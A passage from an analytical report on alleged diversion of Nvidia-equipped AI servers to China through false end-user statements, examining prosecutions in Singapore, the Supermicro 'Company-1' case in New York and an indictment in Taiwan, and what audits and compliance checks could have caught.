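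Lawyers for Wei and the Aperia companies said their clients would contest every charge. They asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time and pointed out that the deals had to comply with several countries' rules (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). US chip rules did change repeatedly in those years, but the charges are about who would use the servers, and a buyer normally knows its own plans whatever the rules are. The argument might work better if the defendants misunderstood the term "end user", since a cloud company could honestly call itself the end user while renting its machines to others.

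On November 13, 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates these transactions from May 2024 to February 2025 and lists the next hearing for January 4, 2027.

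Police haven't linked the 917 servers to the US$250 million that prosecutors attributed to Wei and Woon. If the two figures refer to the same goods, each server cost about US$273,000, a normal price for an eight-GPU machine.

### What officials knew about the servers

At his press conference on March 3, 2025, Home Affairs Minister K. Shanmugam said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and might fall under US export controls, but he couldn't confirm either point or say how many servers there were. He didn't know whether Malaysia was their final destination and saw some basis for assuming they had gone elsewhere, but he declined to speculate about China or the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

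Shanmugam said Singapore could not see what happened beyond its borders and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. Malaysia was investigating whether anyone had broken its laws, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore adds charges for duo held in server fraud case* (2025). Malaysia doesn't appear to have published a result.

A Singapore billing address is also very weak evidence that a server is in Singapore. Gao and Hawkins (2025), in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, report that Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, while chips shipped there made up less than 1% of its revenue. Most of that gap could be innocent, because multinational companies often pay from one country for equipment in another.

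The Malaysian route doesn't by itself prove that anyone lied about the end user. Aperia could have been the true end user of servers in a Malaysian data center if it kept control of them. Prosecutors need evidence that Aperia planned to pass the servers to someone else.

### Why Singapore charged fraud on the sellers

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects local companies to take them into account. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* explains that a false statement made in Singapore about where restricted goods are going can still be a crime there. The maximum sentence for this kind of fraud is 20 years in prison on each charge.

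Shanmugam described fraud as making false statements to get people to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. On this theory, Dell, Supermicro and Asus are the victims, even though nobody has accused the buyers of failing to pay. The sellers lost the chance to decide who received their machines, and BIS could ask them where the machines went.

The theory also spares prosecutors the difficult task of finding any of the servers in China, and perhaps even of proving that the chips needed a US licence. If Aperia International told Dell that it would use the servers while planning to sell them to Superphi, the statement was false wherever the servers went next.

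Prosecutors may have to show that the statements mattered to the sellers. US exporters generally needed no licence for Malaysia at the time, so the defence could argue that Dell would have sold the machines even if it had known about a Malaysian buyer. The best evidence on that point would be Dell's order forms and emails, and testimony from its compliance staff.

Singapore's agencies may also have been deceived. Shanmugam said customs documents might have misstated the servers' final destination, and customs officers opened a separate inquiry. The fraud charges police have described so far concern statements to suppliers.

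### What the buyers allegedly told the sellers

Police refer only to "communications" with the suppliers, so the alleged lies could be in signed forms, emails or both. But the March 2025 charge sheets use language typical of an end-user statement. They accuse Wei and Woon of falsely stating that nobody except the authorised consignee or end users would receive the goods.

The right-hand column below lists records that could disprove each claim. Police haven't said which of these they have.

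| Alleged claim | Seller | Records that could disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| An Aperia company would be the end user | Dell, Supermicro and Asus | Aperia's sales invoices and shipping papers |
| Only authorised parties would receive the servers | Dell and Supermicro | Delivery notes with another company's name |
| Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them out | Supermicro | A sales contract, or the absence of leases and data center space |
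| Li was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life | Supermicro | Payroll, company and bank records |

Li's alleged story could explain why a company with no AI work of its own would buy far more servers than it needed, because a leasing business buys servers for other companies to use. Supermicro could have tested the story by asking for a data center contract and the names of the first tenants. US$140 million would buy roughly 500 eight-GPU servers, which need about five megawatts of power.

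Supermicro might not have found Li by checking a company register. Prosecutors told the court that he and his wife were closely associated with a nominee shareholder, who holds shares on someone else's behalf, in one of the companies in the case. If the register listed other people instead of Li, a clerk who checked it could have accepted him as an ordinary employee.

Payment records might have helped more. Li is charged with accessing another company's bank account without authorisation, and he allegedly used it in June 2024 to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life. A seller that received money from that account would have seen an unfamiliar payer. However, the recipients aren't named in the public description of the case, and Li allegedly made his statements to Supermicro seven months before the transfers.

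### What an end-user statement does

An end-user statement can contain both a claim about the present and a promise about the future. The claim "We are buying these servers for our own use" is false when signed if the buyer has already agreed to resell them. The promise "We will not transfer these servers" may be honest when made, even if the buyer later breaks it. For example, a start-up that signs in good faith, then runs out of money and sells its machines may have breached its contract with the seller, but it didn't necessarily commit fraud.

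The date on the statement can help investigators tell these situations apart. Aperia International allegedly began selling to Superphi and NJ Global in May 2024, and the false statements to suppliers allegedly continued until February 2025. A buyer that had already resold servers for months would struggle to claim it expected to keep the next batch.

A written statement also shifts some of the blame for diversion from the seller to the buyer, because the seller can show that it received a false answer. An unresolved red flag weakens that protection, so a signed form protects sellers most on small, ordinary orders, but these are the orders for which they are least likely to request one.

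An end-user statement records what the buyer said before delivery. Nobody updates it when the server moves to another warehouse, so it can't show where the server is. Only later evidence, such as an inspection or a support call from the site, can show whether the server arrived and stayed.

A promise to Dell also doesn't automatically bind the next owner. Prosecutors charged Superphi and NJ Global with acquiring the servers despite reasonable grounds to believe that they were the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud, not with lying to a manufacturer. Dell could require its buyer to obtain a similar promise before any resale, but a buyer that claims to be the end user has no reason to mention a resale.

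### Deceived sellers or careless ones?

Aperia presented itself as a cloud business, so it would have been a plausible server customer for any of the three manufacturers. If the same group misled all three, its story was probably good enough to pass a normal sales check. Each manufacturer could see only its own orders, so it may not have known how many servers Aperia was buying in total.

The size of the purchases weakens this defence. If the 917 servers had eight GPUs each, a company that planned to run them would have needed about nine megawatts of power. Even a third of them would have needed three megawatts. As with EarthMade's order, a site visit would have cost very little compared with the purchases.

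Dell and Supermicro also had some warning. Gao and Hawkins cite a December 2024 report by the technology publication The Information that Nvidia had asked both companies to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that those customers still had their servers. The alleged deception continued for about two more months. It isn't public whether either company visited Aperia, or whether someone at a manufacturer sent the anonymous tip.

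Supermicro's sales to Luxuriate Your Life are harder to defend on the public facts. A journalist at Shanmugam's press conference said the company was registered in 2021, so it would have been about two years old when Li allegedly approached Supermicro. Its name doesn't suggest a data center business. Supermicro may have better evidence on file, such as a lease or a reference from a data center, but if it relied mainly on Li's word, it took a large risk.

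Neither manufacturer has explained publicly how it checked these buyers, and neither had answered requests for comment when Gao and Hawkins published their report. In November 2026, a Supermicro spokesperson said the company "maintains a robust compliance program", according to Prior (2026). That statement doesn't describe what its staff asked Li. Those details may not come out at trial either, since the manufacturers aren't defendants. But the defence has a reason to ask what their sales staff knew, because it would be harder to argue that a seller who already knew the truth was deceived.

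### Getting the seller's file across a border

Singapore's police needed the sellers' records to check what the buyers had told them. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), police couldn't rely only on declarations in Singapore and had to compare them with records from the countries where servers came from and ended up.

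The ministry accused Supermicro of giving only "limited cooperation". It said Singapore raised the problem with US authorities on July 7, 2025, and repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help from September. A Supermicro spokesperson disputed the accusation, telling reporters that the company had voluntarily provided information and engaged with every request from Singapore.

The dispute arose in a related investigation of Megaspeed, the cloud company that had bought servers from Aivres. According to Gerut (2026), Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer. Supermicro's records could still be useful if Megaspeed obtained Supermicro servers through another buyer, because the serial numbers would identify the original order.

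In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they lacked the evidence to establish that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences relating to possibly inaccurate declarations. The ministry doesn't say whether Supermicro's records could have changed that conclusion. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. The United States put the company on its trade blacklist on November 23, alleging that it had diverted advanced chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

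Singapore's police can't use the EAR to demand a manufacturer's records. They can question a manufacturer's local branch, such as the Dell branch mentioned in the charges against Lim. They depend on the company's goodwill or on help from US authorities to get files held in California.

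## Supermicro's $2.5 billion customer in Southeast Asia

Prosecutors in Singapore treat Supermicro as a victim of its customers' deception, but in a much larger case in New York, prosecutors allege that one of Supermicro's founders helped a customer deceive the company. A Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and allegedly sent huge numbers of them to China. One of the three defendants has pleaded guilty, but the founder denies the charges, so most of the details are still allegations.

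In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Liaw, 71, co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The charges don't name the manufacturer, but Supermicro (2026) confirmed the same day that the three men were connected with it. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and dropped Sun as a contractor.

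The indictment refers to servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Supermicro's waybills could therefore be accurate without showing any later shipment to China.

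Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies Company-1 as the Bangkok company OBON and names the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers. Its sources are anonymous. When the article came out in May 2026, US authorities hadn't publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON or Supermicro, and Bloomberg couldn't reach OBON.

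As with English's order, the sales would have been legal if the declared end user had been the real one, so Supermicro's compliance staff had to find out whether it was.

### The end-user papers

Liaw and Chang allegedly directed Company-1's executives to place the orders while working with brokers who had customers in China. The defendants and the executives prepared false documents that presented Company-1 as the end user to get Supermicro to approve the sales. When somebody questioned the purchases, the defendants exchanged draft answers with false information about Company-1's sales and operations, according to the indictment as quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.

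The manufacturer in English's case had an easier task, because English himself drew attention to his partners. Liaw and Chang were in a position to know which answers would satisfy Supermicro's staff, and could have corrected a bad answer before the staff saw it.

BIS advises sellers to compare a customer's statements with one another, but this works poorly if an insider has helped write them. Supermicro's staff needed evidence from someone neither the customer nor the sales team controlled. They could have called the data center that was supposed to house the servers, or some of the businesses that were supposed to use them.

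### The shipment holds

In the quarter that ended in June 2024, Company-1 brought in about $99.7 million and was Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer worldwide. Bloomberg reports that Supermicro audited Company-1 that October and paused shipments because its purchases had risen so quickly. The compliance team imposed another hold in April 2025 but soon lifted it.

Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to remove the holds. Prosecutors say the defendants, knowing the shipments would go to China, also pressured compliance staff to authorise them. Staff who resisted Liaw would have been defying a founder and board member.

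In January 2025, after the US government announced the AI Diffusion Rule, Liaw allegedly wrote to a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later, he promised to ship all of an order for "512 x B200" by February, according to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips* (Gerut, 2026). If he meant 512 GPUs, they would fill 64 eight-GPU servers. Sellers can legally rush to deliver goods before a licence requirement takes effect, so these messages don't by themselves show that Liaw knew about any diversion.

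Between late April and mid-May 2025, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China. That was about five times what Company-1 had spent in the quarter ending June 2024. If Supermicro had kept its April hold until June, it could probably have stopped much of this.

It isn't clear from the public accounts who approved lifting either hold, or on what evidence. A seller could allow only its compliance team to lift a hold, require a written reason, and bar sales staff from the decision. A founder could still call a compliance officer privately, but the officer would have to record a reason.

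### Proof of data center space

Chang allegedly helped produce false lease agreements as evidence that Company-1 had enough data center capacity, which suggests that Supermicro's staff had asked where it would put the servers. It isn't public whether the defendants invented the leases or exaggerated real ones. Either way, the leases reached the compliance team through people who wanted the sale to go ahead.

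Space for that many servers would have been hard to fake during a site visit. Even if the average server cost $500,000, nearly twice the price in English's case, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 servers. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need about 50 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. A site of that size has its own electrical equipment and an operator who knows its tenants, so Supermicro could have phoned the operator and then sent someone to look.

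If Company-1 is OBON, Supermicro could also have compared the leases with a public announcement. In May 2024, OBON said it would deploy Nvidia servers in what Bloomberg describes as a small data center in Bangkok. OBON could have rented more space later, but it would have needed much more.

A Bloomberg reporter who visited OBON's official address was refused entry, and the lobby directory didn't list the company. The only telephone number on its website was disconnected. The reporter visited after the indictment, so a Supermicro employee who went there in 2024 might have found a busier office.

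### Two audits

Supermicro audited Company-1 twice. For the late 2024 audit, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor who worked for Supermicro, and he helped Company-1's executives manage access to its sites. The compliance team ordered a more rigorous audit for August 2025.

Before the second audit, the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers, which prosecutors describe as non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines. The real ones had already gone to China. Sun said the work would need about 100 people, plus forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. During the audit, a Supermicro compliance employee was allegedly off site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

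Afterwards, Sun told Liaw that the audit had run smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

Neither audit was independent of the sale. A Taiwan manager allegedly picked the 2024 auditor, who was a Supermicro employee, and Company-1 influenced what the auditors saw both times. Supermicro could have hired an outside firm, given it the delivery list and had it visit unannounced. It could also have refused to let Company-1 pay for anything during the visit.

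Supermicro had another reason to be careful, because Nvidia had reportedly asked it and Dell to spot-check their Southeast Asian customers. That request probably didn't prompt Supermicro's first audit of Company-1, which began before the request was reported in December 2024, although Nvidia may have asked well before then. It isn't public whether Supermicro carried out the August 2025 audit for Nvidia or told Nvidia the result.

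Giving manufacturers this job is practical because they know the delivery addresses, which Nvidia often doesn't. But a manufacturer that finds missing servers may lose a large customer and have to explain the sale to BIS. Nvidia could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing some of the auditors itself and having them report to both companies. Nvidia reportedly tightened its checks on AI servers again in mid-2026, after the investigations into Supermicro sales (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*).

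### Why a serial number on a label proves little

An auditor in a warehouse would normally compare the serial numbers on the boxes or machines with the seller's shipping list. Company-1 had received the real servers, so it could have kept their labels. The auditor would therefore learn very little from a perfect match, because a dishonest customer could produce one too.

An auditor can also rule out a replica that doesn't work by switching on the server and checking its electronics. A small management computer inside the server usually stores the chassis serial number, and each GPU stores its own. The auditor can read these numbers with trusted software and compare them with the factory's records. The H100, H200 and B200 also contain secret keys that they can use to sign a fresh message from the auditor, who can then use Nvidia's certificates to confirm that a genuine chip produced the signature.

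Switching on 2,107 servers would take a long time, and a warehouse may not have enough power to run more than a few at once. The auditor can test a random sample instead. If a fraction *f* of the units are dummies, the chance of testing *n* units without finding one is roughly (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table gives the smallest sample that has at least a 95% chance of including a dummy.

| Share of units that are dummies | Units to test |
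|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| Half | 5 |
| A quarter | 11 |
| A tenth | 29 |

If the allegations are right and the real servers had all been moved elsewhere, switching on one machine would have exposed the scheme. Even if nine in ten had been genuine, an auditor could probably have found a dummy by testing 29 machines. The auditor has to choose which machines to test, however, because the customer could present only genuine ones. If the warehouse has no suitable power supply, the auditor can take the machines to a nearby data center.

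Like an installation report, this test shows only where a server was on one day, so a seller would have to repeat it or find another way to learn that the server has moved.

### The Commerce Department's inspection

In December 2025, a BIS officer visited a Company-1 warehouse for a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are at the location listed in their paperwork. Some of the dummy servers from the August audit were there again. Before the visit, Sun and another broker had allegedly removed serial-number labels and attached others to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

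Sun allegedly told the officer that his name was "Michael" and that he worked for Company-1's law firm. The officer could have called the law firm to check, and could have asked to speak to the engineers who ran the servers. A company with thousands of AI servers would employ such engineers, and an impostor would find it harder to pose as one than as a lawyer, because he would have to improvise answers about cooling or failed parts.

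It isn't clear whether the officer believed what the group had staged. BIS was already suspicious and had asked, several days after the August audit, for a halt to all shipments to Company-1. That request was still in effect when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026, so the December visit didn't restore the trade. The recording from the warehouse gave prosecutors some of their most vivid evidence.

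The preparations suggest that Company-1 knew about the visit in advance. Officials may have to give notice because they are working in another country and need access to private property. They could still withhold the list of serial numbers until they arrive, and choose then which machines to check.

### What Supermicro's own files showed

Supermicro had accurate figures for its own sales, even with false papers in the file. Sales of $2.5 billion over the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025 average more than $310 million a quarter, three times the amount that had put Company-1 in eleventh place. The Wire China (2026) calculates that Company-1 supplied one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned in that period. Some cloud companies grew just as fast during the AI boom, so this growth justified hard questions but didn't prove diversion.

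The audit counted 2,107 servers, which would be worth about $1.05 billion at $500,000 each. BIS's August request should have stopped later deliveries, so Supermicro had probably delivered most of the $2.5 billion of servers by then. Unless the average server cost well over $1 million, the three warehouses couldn't have held everything Company-1 had bought. This may have an innocent explanation, because the audit may have covered only some orders and some servers may have cost more than $500,000. But the count should have prompted Supermicro to ask where the rest were.

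Company-1 was ordering more servers while about 2,000 sat in boxes in warehouses, which was odd. AI chips lose value as newer ones come out, so a company that buys them for its own use wants them running within weeks. Construction delays can leave a customer with nowhere to install its servers, but Company-1 had supposedly leased enough data center space. An auditor who accepted both the leases and the warehouse count should have asked why the servers weren't in the data center.

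Supermicro could also have asked how Company-1 planned to earn its money back. To recover $2.5 billion over five years, a cloud company would need $500 million a year from customers, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. A company with that much revenue would be well known to anyone renting GPUs in the region, and its largest customers could have confirmed that they were using its machines.

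Outsiders could also see part of the pattern in import records. Records from the data platform Big Trade Data show that OBON's imports in the customs category for AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 hold and climbed in April and May 2025. These dates fit the indictment's account of Company-1, which supports Bloomberg's identification. But import records can't show that the servers stayed in Thailand. Checking that would also require records of what left the country.

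### Supermicro's claim to be a victim

Charles Liang, Supermicro's chief executive and another of its founders, wrote to stakeholders in March 2026 that the company appeared to have been "a victim of the elaborate schemes" of the three men (Supermicro, 2026). He said they had deceived federal authorities and the company's compliance team.

The allegations support his account of the compliance team. The defendants would not have needed 100 people to set up dummy servers if the company's inspectors had been in on the plan. Supermicro's staff twice held up shipments to a very profitable customer and ordered two audits, and prosecutors say the defendants had to deceive or pressure them to keep the servers moving. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro.

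The claim is weaker for the company as a whole. Liaw was a director and senior executive, and Supermicro received the revenue from the sales he promoted. BIS warns in its guidance that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. If prosecutors prove that Liaw knew where the servers were going, Supermicro would have trouble arguing that only outsiders knew. It could reply that he hid the truth from the people responsible for acting on it.

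Liang's statement that the men deceived federal authorities also needs some qualification, because BIS had asked for a halt to shipments months before its officer saw the dummy servers.

Critics point to Supermicro's 2006 guilty plea for illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. On six occasions between 2001 and 2003, servers and parts went to a distributor in Dubai and then on to Iran. Gerut reports that Supermicro paid three government departments about $455,000 in fines and settlements, and that it had set up an export control programme before it was formally charged. Officials said its senior director of strategic sales knew or had reason to know about the US embargo.

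Supermicro had already learned from the Iran case that a buyer in a permitted country could pass its machines on to a forbidden one, so it can't easily say that this kind of diversion was hard to foresee. But the case is weak evidence about anyone's conduct in 2024, because it is two decades old and involved far less equipment, and the government charged none of the three founders.

Supermicro had also decided to bring Liaw back. He left after an accounting scandal in 2018, returned as an adviser in 2021 and became a senior executive again the following year. He rejoined the board in December 2023, and prosecutors allege that the scheme was fully under way five months later. The earlier scandal was a reason to limit his influence over compliance decisions, although it didn't involve exports and so wasn't a warning of this case.

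### The 2024 internal review

In August 2024, Supermicro's directors formed a special committee after the company's auditor, EY, questioned the integrity of management. EY resigned that October. The committee also reviewed exports, and *Super Micro's export control issues* (Usvyatsky, 2026) quotes the committee's findings on them. The committee saw no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to get around export rules or knew that products might be diverted, and it concluded that the company seemed to have a "reasonable program" for compliance.

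In October 2024, while the committee was at work, Supermicro's compliance team paused shipments to Company-1. That doesn't contradict the committee's findings, since staff can audit a fast-growing customer without suspecting diversion. But the committee reassured investors about the compliance programme during the same period that an insider was allegedly defeating it.

The review was fairly narrow. The committee examined 11 export transactions that EY had picked out, some sales data, and the emails of 34 people. Usvyatsky notes that EY was concerned about illegal shipments to Russia. The public summary doesn't show whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1, and a clean result for sales connected with Russia would be weak evidence about a customer in Thailand. The defendants also allegedly used encrypted messaging apps, and a search of company email could easily miss those messages.

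The 2024 conclusion therefore gives investors little evidence about Company-1. A better review would have started with the fastest-growing customers in countries next to restricted markets and then checked whether their servers existed.

### The 2026 investigation and reforms

In April 2026, Supermicro announced a second investigation. Scott Angel, the newest director, and Tally Liu, who chairs the audit committee, led it, according to Fortune (2026). They hired a different law firm and different forensic accountants from those used in 2024. Liang and his wife own 13.5% of the company, but another Fortune (2026) article reports that this stake would not affect the investigation.

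Supermicro (2026) announced the results on August 20. The investigators reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other sales of restricted products. They found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known about the alleged scheme, or that the company had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or places. They said compliance staff had acted in good faith.

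The findings are narrow. "Current" management excludes Liaw, who had already left. The finding about direct sales would hold even if every allegation were true, because Company-1 wasn't a known restricted party and the servers allegedly reached China indirectly. The investigators also reviewed only some of the other customers.

Supermicro disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct, and dismissed some of them. It didn't say how many or what they had done. It would be useful to know whether any of the technical support staff had handled requests about diverted servers.

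The directors also made recommendations on export compliance, and the board adopted all of them. Supermicro has carried out some, but its announcement doesn't list them. Outsiders can't tell whether it now switches on servers during audits, or whether a sales executive can still influence the end of a hold. In *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, Gerut (2026) describes the details as scant. She also reports that Supermicro didn't follow a recommendation from the 2024 review to replace its chief financial officer immediately, and that he was still in the job 20 months later.

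After the indictment, DeAnna Luna became Supermicro's acting chief compliance officer. She had joined from the chipmaker Intel in October 2024 to run trade compliance. Supermicro also advertised several jobs in import and export compliance. More staff would help with routine checks, but Company-1's case suggests they would also need the authority to refuse a director.

Investigations outside the company are continuing. Supermicro had received a federal grand jury subpoena by June 2026, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has asked for documents about its customers. In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August over another 130 Supermicro servers. Shareholders have also sued, claiming that a former chief growth officer must have known about the illicit sales (Morales, 2026, *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's wife knew*),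 but no court has tested that claim.

### Sun's plea and Liaw's trial

Sun and Liaw both pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, as Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro cofounder, consultant plead not guilty in US AI chip diversion case*. Sun changed his plea in October under a deal with prosecutors and admitted helping to divert servers to China, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. He pleaded guilty to four counts, three matching the conspiracy charges from March and one for obstruction of justice, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026).

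Sun's plea settles his own guilt and makes it much harder to argue that no diversion took place, but it doesn't prove what Liaw knew. The court will sentence Sun in September 2027, six months after Liaw's trial is due to begin. Courts often delay sentencing when a defendant may testify against others, but the published accounts of the deal don't say whether Sun agreed to testify.

Liaw still denies the charges, and some of the published messages could be innocent. An executive who believed that Company-1 was a real cloud business might also call a successful audit "spectacular". In March 2025, a Company-1 executive allegedly sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and then asked about more orders. This exchange is more damaging, because an honest seller would have wanted to know why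 the article worried his customer. Prosecutors also say they have messages among the defendants and others about where in China the servers should go, but the public summaries don't show which of these Liaw wrote or read.

The trial was due to start in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro and argued that the subpoena could produce documents important to the defence. Chang hadn't appeared in court by October 2026. If Supermicro's files on the two holds come out at trial, they may show who lifted the holds and what reasons the compliance staff wrote down.

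## Taiwan: approved buyers, site inspections and 130 diverted servers

Supermicro audited Company-1 after delivering its servers. In Taiwan, staff from Supermicro and Nvidia visited a buyer's data center before the sale, but the buyer allegedly obtained 130 servers that the site couldn't have run. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, indicted nine people, including a manager at Nvidia and two at Supermicro. Two confessed during the investigation, but no court has tested the allegations.

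### The checks before a sale

The prosecutors described stricter checks than those known from any other case here. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a buyer of these high-end AI servers must be on Nvidia's whitelist, document the end user and end use, and agree not to resell the servers. For larger orders, staff from the two companies must also inspect the site.

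Reports differ slightly on what counts as a larger order. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) puts the threshold at more than eight servers, while 王's *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (2026) puts it at eight or more. The Chinese phrase normally includes the number itself, so "eight or more" is probably right.

The sellers' resale ban goes further than US law. An exporter generally needed no licence to sell such a server to an ordinary Taiwanese company, and the company could probably have resold it to a local laboratory without one.

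Nvidia also controls supply. Even an approved buyer needed someone at Nvidia to request a quota of servers for it. For distributors and resellers, Nvidia's partner programme mostly offers rewards, such as better prices for registering a customer and priority access to chips for preferred partners. A distributor can't promise never to resell, so the resale ban has to bind the final buyer. It isn't clear from public accounts whether the distributor in this case had to be on the approved list itself, or whether it had to check its customer independently.

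A laboratory that buys one or two servers would have to get onto the list and sign the papers, but the rule doesn't require a site inspection. A buyer could order up to seven servers, which hold 56 GPUs, without an inspection. A buyer who wanted 130 servers could avoid inspection by splitting them into 19 orders, unless Nvidia or Supermicro adds up a customer's orders over time. Neither company has said publicly whether it does.

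### Three sales and four routes

The declared end user was Flying Tiger Tech, which the news site Domino Theory describes as a server sales company. Its promise to keep 130 servers for itself should have raised a question at once.

Most of the published detail about the preparations comes from *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查* (葉, 2026). In February 2025, Flying Tiger's general manager and the man who actually controlled the company allegedly took control of a firm in Japan to use as a transit point. Flying Tiger then obtained its place on the approved list. In July, after finding Chinese customers, it allegedly began recruiting help from people at Supermicro, the distributor Albatron Technology and the data center company Chief Telecom. The man who controlled Flying Tiger is a fugitive and isn't one of the nine defendants.

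On September 8, the general manager signed Supermicro's end-user statement. He named Flying Tiger as the end user, gave Taiwan as the installation site and promised not to export the servers to parties under US sanctions. The inspection took place two days later, which left little time to check the statement first.

Supermicro's Taiwan branch then agreed to sell the 130 servers, which contained Nvidia's B300 GPUs, through Albatron. Focus Taiwan reports three transactions of 2, 64 and 64 servers. Associated Press reports that 50 servers reached China through Indonesia, 16 went there directly, 8 went through Japan and then Hong Kong, and 56 never left Taiwan.

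The first two transactions total 66 servers, which equals the 50 sent through Indonesia plus the 16 sent directly. The third consisted of the 8 that went through Japan and the 56 that customs stopped. 王 confirms that the 56 were the rest of the third batch, but matching the Indonesian and direct routes to the first two transactions is an inference from the totals.

Prosecutors put the illegal gain at $21,205,531, or about $287,000 for each of the 74 servers that reached China. At that rate, a few servers would have brought in enough to tempt a well-paid manager. TNW's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million, close to double the American price. If Flying Tiger paid roughly $500,000 per server, its gain was a little more than half of the difference. Intermediaries, shipping and payments to helpers could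 account for the rest, or the Chinese buyers may have paid less than $1 million.

SETN's *輝達、美超微台灣高層涉盜賣高階伺服器 中國背後主導3藏鏡人現形* identifies the alleged buyers as a Chinese company called Leading and a firm in Shanghai. It also reports that investigators are looking for other accomplices and checking whether Chinese officials were involved.

### Who paid Supermicro

At $500,000 each, the 130 servers would cost $65 million. Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger lacked the funds and that the money came from a Chinese company.

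Supermicro would normally have looked into where Flying Tiger got its money. Albatron's general manager, surnamed Lu, allegedly avoided this review by routing the purchase through Albatron, which paid in advance on Flying Tiger's behalf. Supermicro's accounts would therefore have shown ordinary-looking payments from a publicly traded distributor.

As with English's deposit, Supermicro could have asked for proof that the end user was paying. If Albatron had objected that this information was confidential, Supermicro could have offered to let an outside accountant read the bank statements. The request would have been reasonable for a $65 million order from a little-known firm.

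According to 葉 (2026), *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年*, prosecutors also accuse Lu, a Supermicro manager surnamed Lin and a third man of using the server deals to take about NT$39.2 million (some $1.2 million) from Albatron through four false invoices for services that nobody had provided. An accountant who asked for evidence of those services could have uncovered part of the scheme.

The Taipei Exchange, where Albatron's shares trade, later fined the company NT$1 million (about $31,000) for major failures in its sales and purchasing controls, according to SETN's *違法轉運高階伺服器至中國！青雲高層遭聲押 櫃買祭百萬重罰*. The fine was about a ninth of the alleged gain on a single server. The exchange also told Albatron to submit an improvement plan.

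### Could the data center run 130 servers?

Nvidia's published figure for its own eight-GPU B300 system is about 14 kilowatts. If Supermicro's servers draw about the same, 130 of them would need:

130 × 14 kilowatts = 1,820 kilowatts, or about 1.8 megawatts

Cooling would add to this. The 10 kilowatts per server assumed for the earlier cases suits H100 machines better.

Chief Telecom's quotation originally offered 100 kilowatts of power, according to SETN's *盜賣晶片藏鏡人／真機房一招騙稽查 排線燈號會亮連專家也中招*, which carries a report from the magazine Mirror Weekly. Lin allegedly changed the figure to 1.3 megawatts and passed the document to Chang, the accused Nvidia manager.

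| Power supply | B300 servers it could run at 14 kilowatts each |
|---|---|
| 100 kilowatts, in the original quotation | 7 |
| 1.3 megawatts, in the altered quotation | 92 |
| 1.8 megawatts | 130 |

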